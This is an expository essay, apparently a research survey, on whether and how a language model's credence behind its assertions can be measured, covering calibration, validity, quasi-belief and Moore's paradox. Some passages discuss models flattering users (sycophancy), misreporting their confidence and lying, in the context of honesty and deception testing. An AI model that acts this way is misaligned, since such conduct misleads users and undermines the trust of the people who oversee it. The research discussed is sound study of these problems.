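# Measuring the credence behind a language model's assertions

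## What is a credence, and what would it take to measure one behind an assertion?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Much of that text consists of assertions, which are sentences that present something as true in the speaker's own voice. Suppose someone asks a model who directed the film *Fight Club*, and the model answers, "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*." The answer is correct, but it doesn't show how sure the model is. A person could give the same answer whether they were practically certain or only half remembered the name and slightly preferred it to the alternatives. Philosophers call such a degree of confidence a credence and place it on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Measuring the credence behind the model's answer would require a procedure for finding out whether it is nearer, say, 0.6 or 0.99.

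Researchers routinely attribute credences to models. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examined this practice using the *Fight Club* example and argued that most researchers mean these attributions literally, as descriptions of a state the model is in. They also argued that the usual techniques may fail to track that state even if it exists. Part of the reason is how a model produces its words.

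### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. This estimate is the token's output probability. To compute it, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which turns its input into new long lists of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity.

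To produce an answer, a program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called sampling. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the first draw might give "David" and the next "Fincher". Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how even the odds are. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is sampled too, so the final answer depends partly on which reasoning was drawn.

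The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. The model learns facts about films because they help it predict text. For example, sentences about the making of *Fight Club* tend to continue with Fincher's name. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on judgements of which answers are better, so that it behaves like an assistant rather than merely continuing a document. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite growing evidence that pretrained models carry well-calibrated signals of uncertainty and that post-training degrades them, leaving the finished model more overconfident. An assured tone may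 therefore owe more to post-training than to what the model learned about film directors.

Neither stage requires the network to store a degree of confidence that Fincher directed the film. If one exists, researchers have to infer it.

### Propositions, beliefs and credences

Confidence is always confidence in a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains propositions as what sentences express, so two sentences with the same meaning express the same proposition. "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", "The director of *Fight Club* was Fincher" and a German translation of either all express one proposition. The Encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives a more formal account, which treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On this account, being certain that Fincher directed the film means being certain that the actual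 world is one of the worlds in which he did. The distinction between sentences and propositions matters in practice for language models because their output probabilities attach to tokens, not to the propositions that credences are about.

To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be true. Belief in this sense is all or nothing, so it does not capture differences in confidence. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson gives the example of someone who believes both that they will go to the gym later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow, but is far more confident about the sun. Jackson puts the two credences at about 0.8 and 0.9999. Lennertz (2025) notes in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* that having a 50% credence that it will rain means the same as being 50% confident that it will rain.

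People have long used bets to give these numbers a concrete meaning. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. Bruno de Finetti held that a credence is such a disposition to bet, whereas Frank Ramsey regarded betting as a way of measuring it. Jackson reports that philosophers have grown wary of tying credence so closely to betting, partly because of a counterexample from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. The monk is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but is indifferent to every bet on it. If such a monk is possible, a credence is distinct from the procedure used to measure it, and the procedure can fail to detect a credence that exists.

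A credence does not have to be a precise number. Jackson would not form a credence of exactly 0.648 that a neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry, and allows that human credences can be vague and can contradict one another. If a method returns 0.87 for Fincher, that precision may not correspond to anything in the model. It is also disputed whether models have beliefs or credences in the sense that people do, but most of the experimental work sets that question aside.

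### Four questions about one answer

Suppose the user now asks the model how sure it is, and it replies, "95%." People treat several different questions about this exchange as one.

First, the truth of the assertion doesn't depend on the 95%. Fincher directed *Fight Club*, as the film's credits show.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and success. Judging it takes many answers: one has to collect those the model gave at 95% confidence, for example, and check whether about 95 in every 100 are right. The usual score, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model can score well even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the limiting case of a model that attaches 0.6 to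 every answer and is right 60% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports something close to this in practice. It compares several confidence signals on 842 questions, of which small models from the Qwen2.5 family answered 28% correctly. After recalibration, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of a score based on agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but it also had only half the power to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it stayed close to the overall success rate.

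A measurement of credence is reliable if it gives the same result, say 95%, when the user asks again tomorrow or rewords the question. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. They had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between formats in advance, but the highest they found was 0.25. Stronger models may be more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models the same decision framed in different ways, for instance as a bet or as a trade-off between two kinds of error. The framing changed the behaviour of weaker models considerably and that of the strongest very little.

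*SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating AI systems, warns that a measurement can be consistent without measuring anything. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms gives the same result every morning. Similarly, some models report near-maximum confidence whatever the question. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) classes this as a failure of validity, which should be caught before calibration is computed.

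Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the attribute its users want to measure, which psychologists call a construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, not to the test itself. The model's "95%" could be valid as a forecast of whether the answer is right but invalid as a reading of the model's credence. The second interpretation needs a separate argument that the reply should count as 0.95, that other wordings of the question would have produced about the same figure, and that the figure depends on the model's confidence about Fincher rather than, say, a tendency to sound sure.

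The last link is hard to establish because there is no independently known credence to check against. Psychologists have the same problem measuring intelligence or anxiety, so they look for a pattern of evidence, including whether different measures of the same construct agree. When Ghosh and colleagues compared raw stated confidence with a signal read from the network's internal activity, the correlation was 0.086. A correlation this low suggests that at least one of the two is a poor measure of credence, but doesn't show which. High agreement can also be misleading. After they recalibrated both signals separately for each model and set of questions, the correlation over the pooled data rose to 0.83, mostly because some sets were harder than others.

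A hypothetical case shows how widely calibration and validity can diverge. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about who directed which film, half about well-known films and half about obscure ones, and we can see the models' credences.

| Model | Films | Credence in its answer | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | well known | 0.90 | 70% | 45 of 50 |
| A | obscure | 0.50 | 70% | 25 of 50 |
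| B | well known | 0.99 | 99% | 45 of 50 |
| B | obscure | 0.95 | 95% | 25 of 50 |

Model A always reports 70% and is right 70 times in 100, so its reports are perfectly calibrated. But its credence is always either 0.90 or 0.50, so every report is off by 20 points. Those credences are perfectly calibrated too. Since two different sets of numbers for the same answers both pass the calibration test, passing it cannot show that a number is the model's credence. Model B reports its credences exactly, but they are poorly calibrated, especially on obscure films, where it is nearly certain and right half the time. Its calibration error is 0.27.

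Most research on calibration compares confidence with correctness, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes, and so would prefer model A. A smaller body of work tries to score what B does well. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual formula for a response of *L* sentences:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|\mathrm{dec}(s_l) - \mathrm{conf}(s_l)\right|$$

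Here dec is how decisive a sentence sounds, from 0 to 1, and conf is the model's own confidence in it. If we use stated confidence in place of decisiveness and average over the hundred answers in the table, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1. That table is invented, but for a real model someone has to estimate conf. Yona and colleagues define it through the chance that the model would give a conflicting answer if asked again. The formula then compares two measurements, and it shows faithfulness to the credence only if the measurement of conf is valid.

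### Trust, errors and lies

The most immediate reason to measure a model's credence is to know how far to trust its answers. People who use a model normally see only its words, and they are poor at judging from them whether an answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed participants answers with explanations from three models that are now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants rated the right one higher about 59 or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A confidence score computed from the models' output probabilities was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's judgements improved when the wording of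 the explanation ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure") matched the model's confidence score.

For this purpose, however, any score that predicts correctness will do, whether or not it is a credence, at least while new questions resemble those it was tested on. Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a credence from merely eliciting a useful probability. A model could produce well-calibrated probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated person, and these would serve a user deciding whether to look up the director of *Fight Club* almost as well as credences would.

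To tell a lie from an error, we need to know the model's credence. Suppose the model asserts that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club*. If its credence in that proposition is 0.95, it has a false belief and has reported it faithfully. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes, and better knowledge would correct them. If its credence is 0.05, the model has also misreported its credence, and more facts about cinema will not fix that. The words are the same in both cases. A true assertion can also misreport credence, as when a model with a credence of 0.3 that David Fincher directed the film says that he certainly did. Not every misreport is a lie, since deception means misleading someone knowingly and the mismatch may be only a habit of phrasing left over from training. But as Smolin and Wilder point out, evaluators who test for deception presuppose that the model has beliefs against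 which to judge what it says. A test for lying under pressure therefore needs a measure of those beliefs.

### Ways of estimating the missing column

For a real model, the credence column of the table is blank. Researchers have tried to fill it in by several routes:

- They ask the model whether it is true or false that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and read off the output probability of "True".
- They ask who directed the film a hundred times and take the share of answers that name Fincher.
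- They ask the model how confident it is and record the words or number it gives.
- They collect its credences in related propositions, such as that Fincher directed the film and that he did not, and check whether these fit together as probabilities should.
- They offer it bets or other decisions that turn on who directed the film and work backwards from its choices.
- They treat the credence as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that they infer from the pattern in many different answers.
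- They train a probe, a small separate model, to read truth or confidence from the network's internal activity.

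## Can we measure a model's credence without deciding whether it has beliefs?

For a real language model, the credence column may be blank because nobody has found the right method yet, or because there is no credence to find. Philosophers disagree about whether models believe anything, partly because they disagree about what belief is, and experimenters have to proceed without a consensus. More cautious vocabulary doesn't settle the question. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue, a speaker replaces "beliefs" with "probability distribution", then "belief-like representation", then "risk representations", and the audience objects every time.

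A new word helps only if it has a definition that someone can apply. Researchers have proposed several definitions that leave open whether models have beliefs. They refer to different quantities, and only some of them allow for a measurement to be wrong.

### Definitions that leave the question open

The philosopher David Chalmers starts from interpretationism, a theory of what belief is. In a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which Smolin and Wilder cite, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The idea goes back at least to Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) discussed systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. On this theory, a system's inner workings don't matter in themselves. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism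 about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* imagines a being of solid balsa wood that always acts and reacts like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. An interpretationist has to say that this being believes they are hideous.

Most philosophers don't think that the right behaviour is enough for belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore uses the interpretationist's definition of belief to define a new term, "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes *p*. Chalmers calls this position quasi-interpretivism, and it makes no claim about belief itself. Even a simple system can have quasi-beliefs, as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map does about the shape of the flat. Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. For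 example, a model that quasi-desires to be helpful, and quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, will tend to give that solution.

As defined, quasi-belief is all or nothing, so measuring confidence requires a graded version. We could say that a model has a quasi-credence of 0.8 in a proposition if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something 80% confident that the proposition is true. This is a natural extension, but it requires behaviour that differs between degrees of confidence. A vacuum cleaner that steers around a chair quasi-believes that the chair is there. To attribute a quasi-credence of 0.8 to it, we would need to find something it would do at 80% confidence but not at 95%.

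Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with the user, without deciding whether models have beliefs. They use "beliefs" to mean the probability estimates they elicit from a model, a usage they take from behavioural economics. They call these estimates "behavioral commitments" and don't assume that they correspond to anything inside the model. If a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.7, then raises it to 0.95 after hearing the user's opinion but no new evidence, they count the change as sycophantic regardless of what caused it inside the model.

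Smolin and Wilder ask only whether attributing a belief helps an observer predict what a model will do. They infer a single number from some of the model's answers about a case and test whether that number predicts the rest. If it does, they consider "degree of belief" a useful description of the number. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

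These definitions can give different answers for the same model. Suppose a model replies "95%" when asked how sure it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but turns down bets that anyone more than 70% confident should take. When asked repeatedly who directed the film, it names someone else four times in ten. By the *BASIL* definition, 0.95 is the model's belief, at least under that way of asking. Smolin and Wilder would treat the reply as one noisy reading and would probably infer a lower number from all the answers. The quasi-credence is the one that best makes sense of the whole pattern, and if none does, the model may not have one.

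### The case for taking credences literally

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean something stronger than any of this. They begin by noting that researchers write that a model is confident in a proposition and support the statement with measurements, so presumably the researchers are trying to describe a fact about the model. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what the researchers mean instead.

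Keeling and Street conclude that when researchers say "the model is 95% confident", they generally mean it literally. They argue against two other readings. The first is that the sentence is shorthand for a statement about output probabilities. They reply that this would work only for propositions about which token comes next, and researchers attribute confidence in many other kinds of propositions. The second is that it is shorthand for a statement about a useful number, such as a score for deciding which answers to double-check. Keeling and Street respond that researchers say they want honest models, which would report their own confidence faithfully, and that some researchers warn that good calibration might be mere imitation. That warning makes sense only if there is a further fact that a useful number might fail to match.

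If so, the existence of credences matters a great deal. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Two chemists who disagreed about how much phlogiston a piece of charcoal contained were both wrong, and more accurate scales would not have helped them. Likewise, if models have no credences, it is false that a model's credence is 0.95 and also false that it is 0.6. Keeling and Street call this a presupposition failure, and it would affect every literal attribution of a credence to a model.

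Decision theorists have two accounts of what a credence is, and the accounts differ on what would have to exist for the attributions to be true. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that, together with desires, cause a person's behaviour. Behaviourists hold that credences are a formal summary of a person's choices. They rely on a theorem by Leonard Savage. If someone's preferences meet certain conditions (for example, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then we can represent that person as maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Only one set of credences fits this representation. For a behaviourist, having those credences just means having preferences that can be represented this way.

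Keeling and Street think researchers have the mentalist account in mind. A behaviourist would collect a model's choices, whereas researchers ask the model how confident it is, or repeat a question and count how often it gives each answer. Researchers also hope credences will help show how a model processes information, and a summary of choices can't do that because it doesn't cause anything. Finally, researchers treat a model's credences as the same kind of state as a person's, but in a computer instead of a brain. That requires some form of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a credence because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of.

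Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but call the evidence inconclusive. They set aside models' self-reports, because models learn to reproduce human talk, including talk about confidence. A better argument would show that credences are the best explanation of something models can do. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated space by text commands and then describe the layout. Credences about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Researchers have also trained probes that use a model's internal activity as it processes a sentence to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence is true. So the activity carries some information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out that desires would pass the same test if they correlated with what is true, and that a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

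Their claim about what researchers mean describes the literature as it stood in 2024, and they allow for exceptions. Atwell and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder are clear exceptions, since both say they are not claiming to have found an inner state. One reason for the mentalist reading has also weakened, because Smolin and Wilder do collect choices. Of the 16 answers they elicit about each case, 13 are decisions. Their results would stand even if no model had a credence in the mentalist sense.

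Keeling and Street's point about honesty is harder to answer. If a model's credence is defined as whatever it reports, the model can't misreport it, so a test of honesty has nothing to detect. Quasi-credence handles this better because it depends on the model's behaviour as a whole, and a single report can conflict with the rest. If a model reports 95% confidence but bets as if it were 60% confident, an evaluator could call the report misleading without deciding whether the model has beliefs. The evaluator could not conclude that an inner state of 60% confidence caused the bets, because that is a mentalist claim and needs evidence of such a state.

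### What a measurement must be able to get wrong

*BASIL* defines a model's belief as the estimate elicited from it, so no single estimate can be a wrong measurement of that belief. A thermometer, by contrast, can be wrong because temperature isn't defined as whatever that thermometer shows.

It can still produce an inconsistent set of answers, and this is what Atwell and colleagues look for. One of their tasks is to predict how a conversation will end. Let *X* be the proposition that a negotiation ends in a deal, and *E* a new piece of evidence, say that one side has a deadline. They ask the model how likely *X* is, how likely *E* would be if *X* were true, and how likely *E* would be if *X* were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to assign to *X* once it learns *E*:

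$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \neg X)\,\bigl(1-P(X)\bigr)}$$

Suppose the model's answers are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The formula gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or about 0.67. If the model puts the chance of a deal at 0.85 when told of the deadline, its four estimates are inconsistent. Atwell and colleagues consider this a problem in itself, because a model that updates badly gives bad decision support whatever its internal representations are like. But the inconsistency doesn't show which of the four numbers is wrong, and by their definition none of them misrepresents what the model believes.

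The definition also becomes awkward when there are several ways of asking. Atwell and colleagues use three: they ask the model for a percentage with the randomness turned off, ask for a percentage several times with the randomness on, and ask how many times out of ten it would call the claim true. Suppose these gave 70%, 65% and 80%. Taken strictly, the definition would give the model three beliefs about one proposition. Anyone who thinks one method is more accurate than another is already assuming that both measure the same quantity.

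Smolin and Wilder assume a common quantity behind a model's answers, but in a form that could turn out to be false. They note that a single number can in principle encode any behaviour if the rule that turns it into answers is complicated enough, because its digits could simply list the answers in code. They therefore require that, as the number rises, the model becomes more likely to choose the action that makes sense if the proposition is true. Under that restriction the number may fail to predict the model's answers, and the predictions are much worse for weaker models than for strong ones.

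Quasi-belief needs a similar restriction, which has to come from the words "appropriate scheme of interpretation". Without that restriction, an interpreter could reconcile almost any answer with almost any belief by attributing a suitable desire to the model. For example, a model that names Quentin Tarantino as the director of *Fight Club* might quasi-believe that David Fincher directed it and quasi-desire to mislead.

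Schwitzgebel proposes a concept close to quasi-belief, written "belief*", with conditions that a model can fail to meet. A model believes* a proposition if it consistently affirms it when asked, often brings it up where it is relevant, and rarely denies it or says it doesn't know. It must also draw the obvious conclusions from the proposition and keep doing all of this unless it encounters contrary evidence. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as number 26, and finally concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel concludes that the model probably had no belief* on the question, although models of that time did believe* that Paris is the capital of France. The conditions are deliberately vague, and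 Schwitzgebel would settle borderline cases by asking whether attributing the belief* is good enough for the purpose at hand.

An experimenter can leave open whether models have beliefs, but must still assume that there is a quantity that goes beyond a single answer, concerns the same proposition when the wording changes, and stays stable during the measurement. The experimenter must also assume some limit on how this quantity can show up in behaviour, because otherwise no behaviour could count against a proposed value. Experiments can test all of these assumptions, and a sceptic about machine belief can accept them all.

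### Does "quasi-belief" stay neutral?

Declining to assume that a model has beliefs is different from claiming that it has only quasi-beliefs. The second is a claim about the nature of models and needs an argument, which Chalmers's definition doesn't provide. The prefix "quasi-" suggests something that is not quite the real thing, but people have quasi-beliefs too, since we can interpret their behaviour as that of believers. The abstract of a lecture that Chalmers gave in May 2026 describes models as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

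Congdon (2025) argues in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. This treats the two as alternatives, but by Chalmers's definition a system can have both. The open question is whether a system with a quasi-belief also has the actual belief.

Schwitzgebel expects usage to move in the opposite direction. In Schwitzgebel's view, full belief involves conscious experience, such as feeling surprised when things turn out otherwise. A system without any experience would be at best an in-between case, which is the reason for the asterisk. But Schwitzgebel predicts that the word "belief" will change its meaning in time, because people will find it natural to say that a nursing robot "thinks" the pills are in the second drawer, and they can't pronounce the asterisk. Both shifts in usage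 change how readers interpret a measured number, though not the number itself.

A more serious worry for measurement is that the word makes models seem more like people than they are. Congdon objects that quasi-belief requires so little that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, has it, and that a single prompt can overturn it. When a model is told to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defends attributing beliefs to models where this is useful in practice, but warns that it can be much harder than with humans or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. An evaluator who assumes that quasi-credences work like human credences might measure one in a short quiz and expect it to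 hold when the same model is halfway through a long programming job.

Chalmers argues that a core of consistency is enough for us to interpret a model. This answers a possible objection that models behave too erratically, or too unlike humans, for us to interpret them at all. We can interpret a model where it is consistent, and it has no quasi-beliefs where it isn't. Chalmers thinks current models have a fairly extensive core.

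For something like the capital of France this seems right. The villain example is also weaker than it looks, because an actor who plays a villain doesn't change their mind about anything, and an interpreter who has seen the instruction wouldn't take the villain's lines as sincere. But the reply means that we have to establish quasi-beliefs one domain at a time, and it doesn't carry over easily to degrees of confidence. A model may name Fincher every time and still seem more or less sure depending on how we ask. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, different formats for reporting confidence agreed poorly with one another. A model can therefore have a core of stable quasi-beliefs without having stable quasi-credences.

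### What the sceptics' objections leave standing

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the best-known argument that models don't really believe what they output. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says we have really asked it which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than who walked on the Moon. A model also continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire". For us, these examples differ in their relation to truth, but the model is doing the same thing each time. Shanahan concludes that the bare model has, properly speaking, no notion of truth or falsehood, and so no beliefs.

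Shanahan distinguishes the language model from the complete system that contains it, such as a chatbot. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the complete system has beliefs. For a simple question-answering system of 2022, his answer was no, because it couldn't check its words against the world or use "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. He doesn't claim that no such system could ever have beliefs, and this argument has less force against current systems that look things up, run programs and correct themselves when a result is wrong.

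A researcher who measures quasi-credences can stay out of much of the dispute over whether models have beliefs. Shanahan doesn't object to Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a thing as a rational agent in order to predict it, as long as everyone understands that it is shorthand. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives us some reason, which evidence could defeat, to say that models literally have beliefs, provided that "belief" doesn't require anything as demanding as consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to several sceptical challenges, including the charge that a system whose only input is text can't understand prompts about the outside world, but they describe the data as inconclusive.

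One of Shanahan's points still holds, however, because it concerns which proposition, if any, a probability is about. A model may have learned that sentences about Rwanda's southern neighbour tend to end in "Burundi", and Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. The probability of "little" after "Twinkle twinkle" may be close to 1, even though there is no proposition for the model to be nearly certain of. A high output probability may therefore reflect a familiar phrase, a fact in a novel or a fact about the world, which is a problem for anyone who treats it as a credence, or even a quasi-credence. Other evidence can help, such as the model also planning a journey south from Rwanda through Burundi. Shanahan also claims that the mechanisms inside a bare model can't be sensitive to truth at all. The success of probes in telling true sentences from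 false ones is evidence against this, although a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with truth.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different problem in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's output expresses no proposition and asserts nothing. Someone who says "A bat is stuck in the window" might mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention decides which. In their view, all language depends on intention, because marks and sounds have no meaning until a speaker connects them, at least implicitly, to the conventions of some linguistic community. They say models can't have even implicit intentions of this kind, because training teaches them only how tokens are distributed. In their account, output seems meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced it and give it what they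 call "ersatz meaning".

Part of their case against implicit intentions is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true of the list of numbers that first represents the token, but each later layer recomputes the list using the surrounding words, so the numbers for "bat" differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. They could answer that any set of numbers still allows many interpretations, a more general point that doesn't depend on how the network works.

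Setting aside the question of belief doesn't answer this objection. If a model answers "True" to the statement that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, every method of measuring its credence assumes that the reply is about Fincher and the film. To stay neutral about meaning as well as belief, a researcher has to treat the reply as something we can interpret as an assertion. Hattangadi and Schoubye would allow that, since they agree that people can learn from ersatz meanings. But they also recommend that, other things being equal, we choose the interpretation we can learn the most from, which is usually one that makes the output true. This is risky when measuring confidence, because settling every ambiguity in the model's favour will make its answers look more accurate than they are, and may make conflicting answers seem to agree. Researchers have to fix the interpretation before they check the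 facts, or test it with a further question, such as whether the bat in the window has wings.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but adds that they have meaning within a game of make-believe. Just as a banana can serve as a dagger in a play, text on a screen can serve as a prop for imagining that a character has told us something. We can learn about the real world this way, much as we learn sums from a pocket calculator that doesn't understand arithmetic, because the symbols it displays reliably correspond to the right answers.

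This gives researchers a way to attribute credences without meaning them literally, and it is not one of the two readings that Keeling and Street rule out. But it weakens the case that we can measure anything beyond usefulness. If "95%" is a move in a game, it can be highly reliable even if there is no credence behind it. Asking for the chatbot's true credence would be like asking how sure Sherlock Holmes was of a deduction when the story gives no indication.

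Mallory distinguishes what a chatbot's words mean from what the network producing them represents. A parrot's brain can represent things even if its speech means nothing. So a fictionalist could accept that a probe had found something like a credence about Fincher inside the network. The fictionalist would deny that this state lay behind an assertion, because on this view the chatbot has only fictionally asserted that Fincher directed the film. It would also take further evidence to connect the state in the network with the words on the screen.

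## When does an assertion show what a model believes?

Measuring credence requires a proposition to measure it for, and a model's assertions supply plenty. As a working rule, a researcher can treat each asserted proposition as a candidate belief and ask how high the model's credence in it is, instead of whether the model believes it. If a model asserts that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, its credence in that proposition might be 0.97, or 0.55, or even 0.05 if it asserted it only to please the user.

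With this rule, researchers don't have to decide how much confidence amounts to belief. They still need to justify it, because models also produce many sentences that don't indicate their credences, such as dialogue for a play. Assertions are different because asserting something is linked to believing it. Philosophers have studied this link through a puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942.

### Moore's paradox and the norms of assertion

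Moore's puzzle concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. Someone else could truthfully say the same about her, and she could later say it about her past self, but she can't sensibly assert it now. Moore's explanation was that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe or know it, so the first half of the sentence implies the belief that the second half denies.

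Many philosophers express the link between assertion and belief as a norm, a rule for proper assertion. Under the belief norm, speakers should assert only what they believe. Under the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends, they should assert only what they know. The knowledge norm also explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong. Liars break both norms, but they still rely on the link, because a lie can deceive only listeners who expect speakers to believe what they assert. An assertion is therefore good evidence of belief, although other evidence can outweigh it.

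It doesn't supply a number, however, since credences of 0.85 and 0.999 would both fit a flat assertion. A well-known example about lotteries counts against even a threshold, say 0.9, above which people are entitled to make an assertion. Before the draw in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, your credence that a particular ticket will lose should be 0.999999, yet it seems wrong to tell its owner flatly, "Your ticket won't win." But someone who has read Fincher's name in a good film guide can properly say that he directed the film, although such guides surely contain more than one error per million entries.

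Williamson's explanation is that you don't know the ticket will lose, however likely that is. Others reply that the remark is improper only because it suggests the speaker has inside information about the draw. On either account, speakers don't start asserting things at a fixed level of credence, and a speaker who declines to assert something may still be almost certain of it. A hedge such as "probably" gives a better idea of the speaker's confidence, but it has the same problems as stated confidence.

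The inference from assertion to belief is even weaker when someone has to give an answer. A pub quiz contestant who is 40% confident that the answer is Fincher, and less confident in any other name, will write "Fincher", and nobody assumes they believe it. Many tests of language models also ask for an answer and give no credit for a blank.

### Twelve models and a speaker called Robin

Moore's explanation is about human speakers. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models judge Moore's sentences as people do. They selected 200 simple propositions from candidates generated by a language model, for example that a side gate is closed, and had a character called Robin assert each one in three ways. Robin added "but I don't believe that", as in Moore's sentences, the harmless "but that's okay", or the contradictory "but it isn't". The researchers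 asked eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, whether what Robin said made sense.

Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. But the models differed a good deal on Moore's sentences. When they reasoned before answering, the Qwen models and Haiku mostly rejected them, while the K2 and Gemma models still accepted them about half the time. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models more willing to accept them, so the judgements don't depend on one memorised phrase.

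Zheng and colleagues then put the same sentence in a classroom, where a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it. This makes sense, because Robin has asserted only the comment. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. More lenient judging in the classroom setting seems unlikely to explain all of this, because acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. In another control, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" without reading any of it from the worksheet, and acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. For most models, then, the judgement depends on whether Robin is asserting the words.

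A model could get this right by working out what Robin must believe in order to speak as she does, or by recalling a rule about such sentences. To tell these apart, the researchers used a standard theory of communication in which a listener reasons about a speaker:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)$$

Here *u* is what Robin says and *s* is a situation she might be in, including her evidence and beliefs. $S_1$ is the probability that she would say *u* in that situation, $P(s)$ is the probability of the situation before she speaks, and $L_1$ is its probability after the listener hears her. If Robin would never say *u* in some situation, $S_1$ is zero there, so a listener who hears *u* must rule that situation out, however probable it was before.

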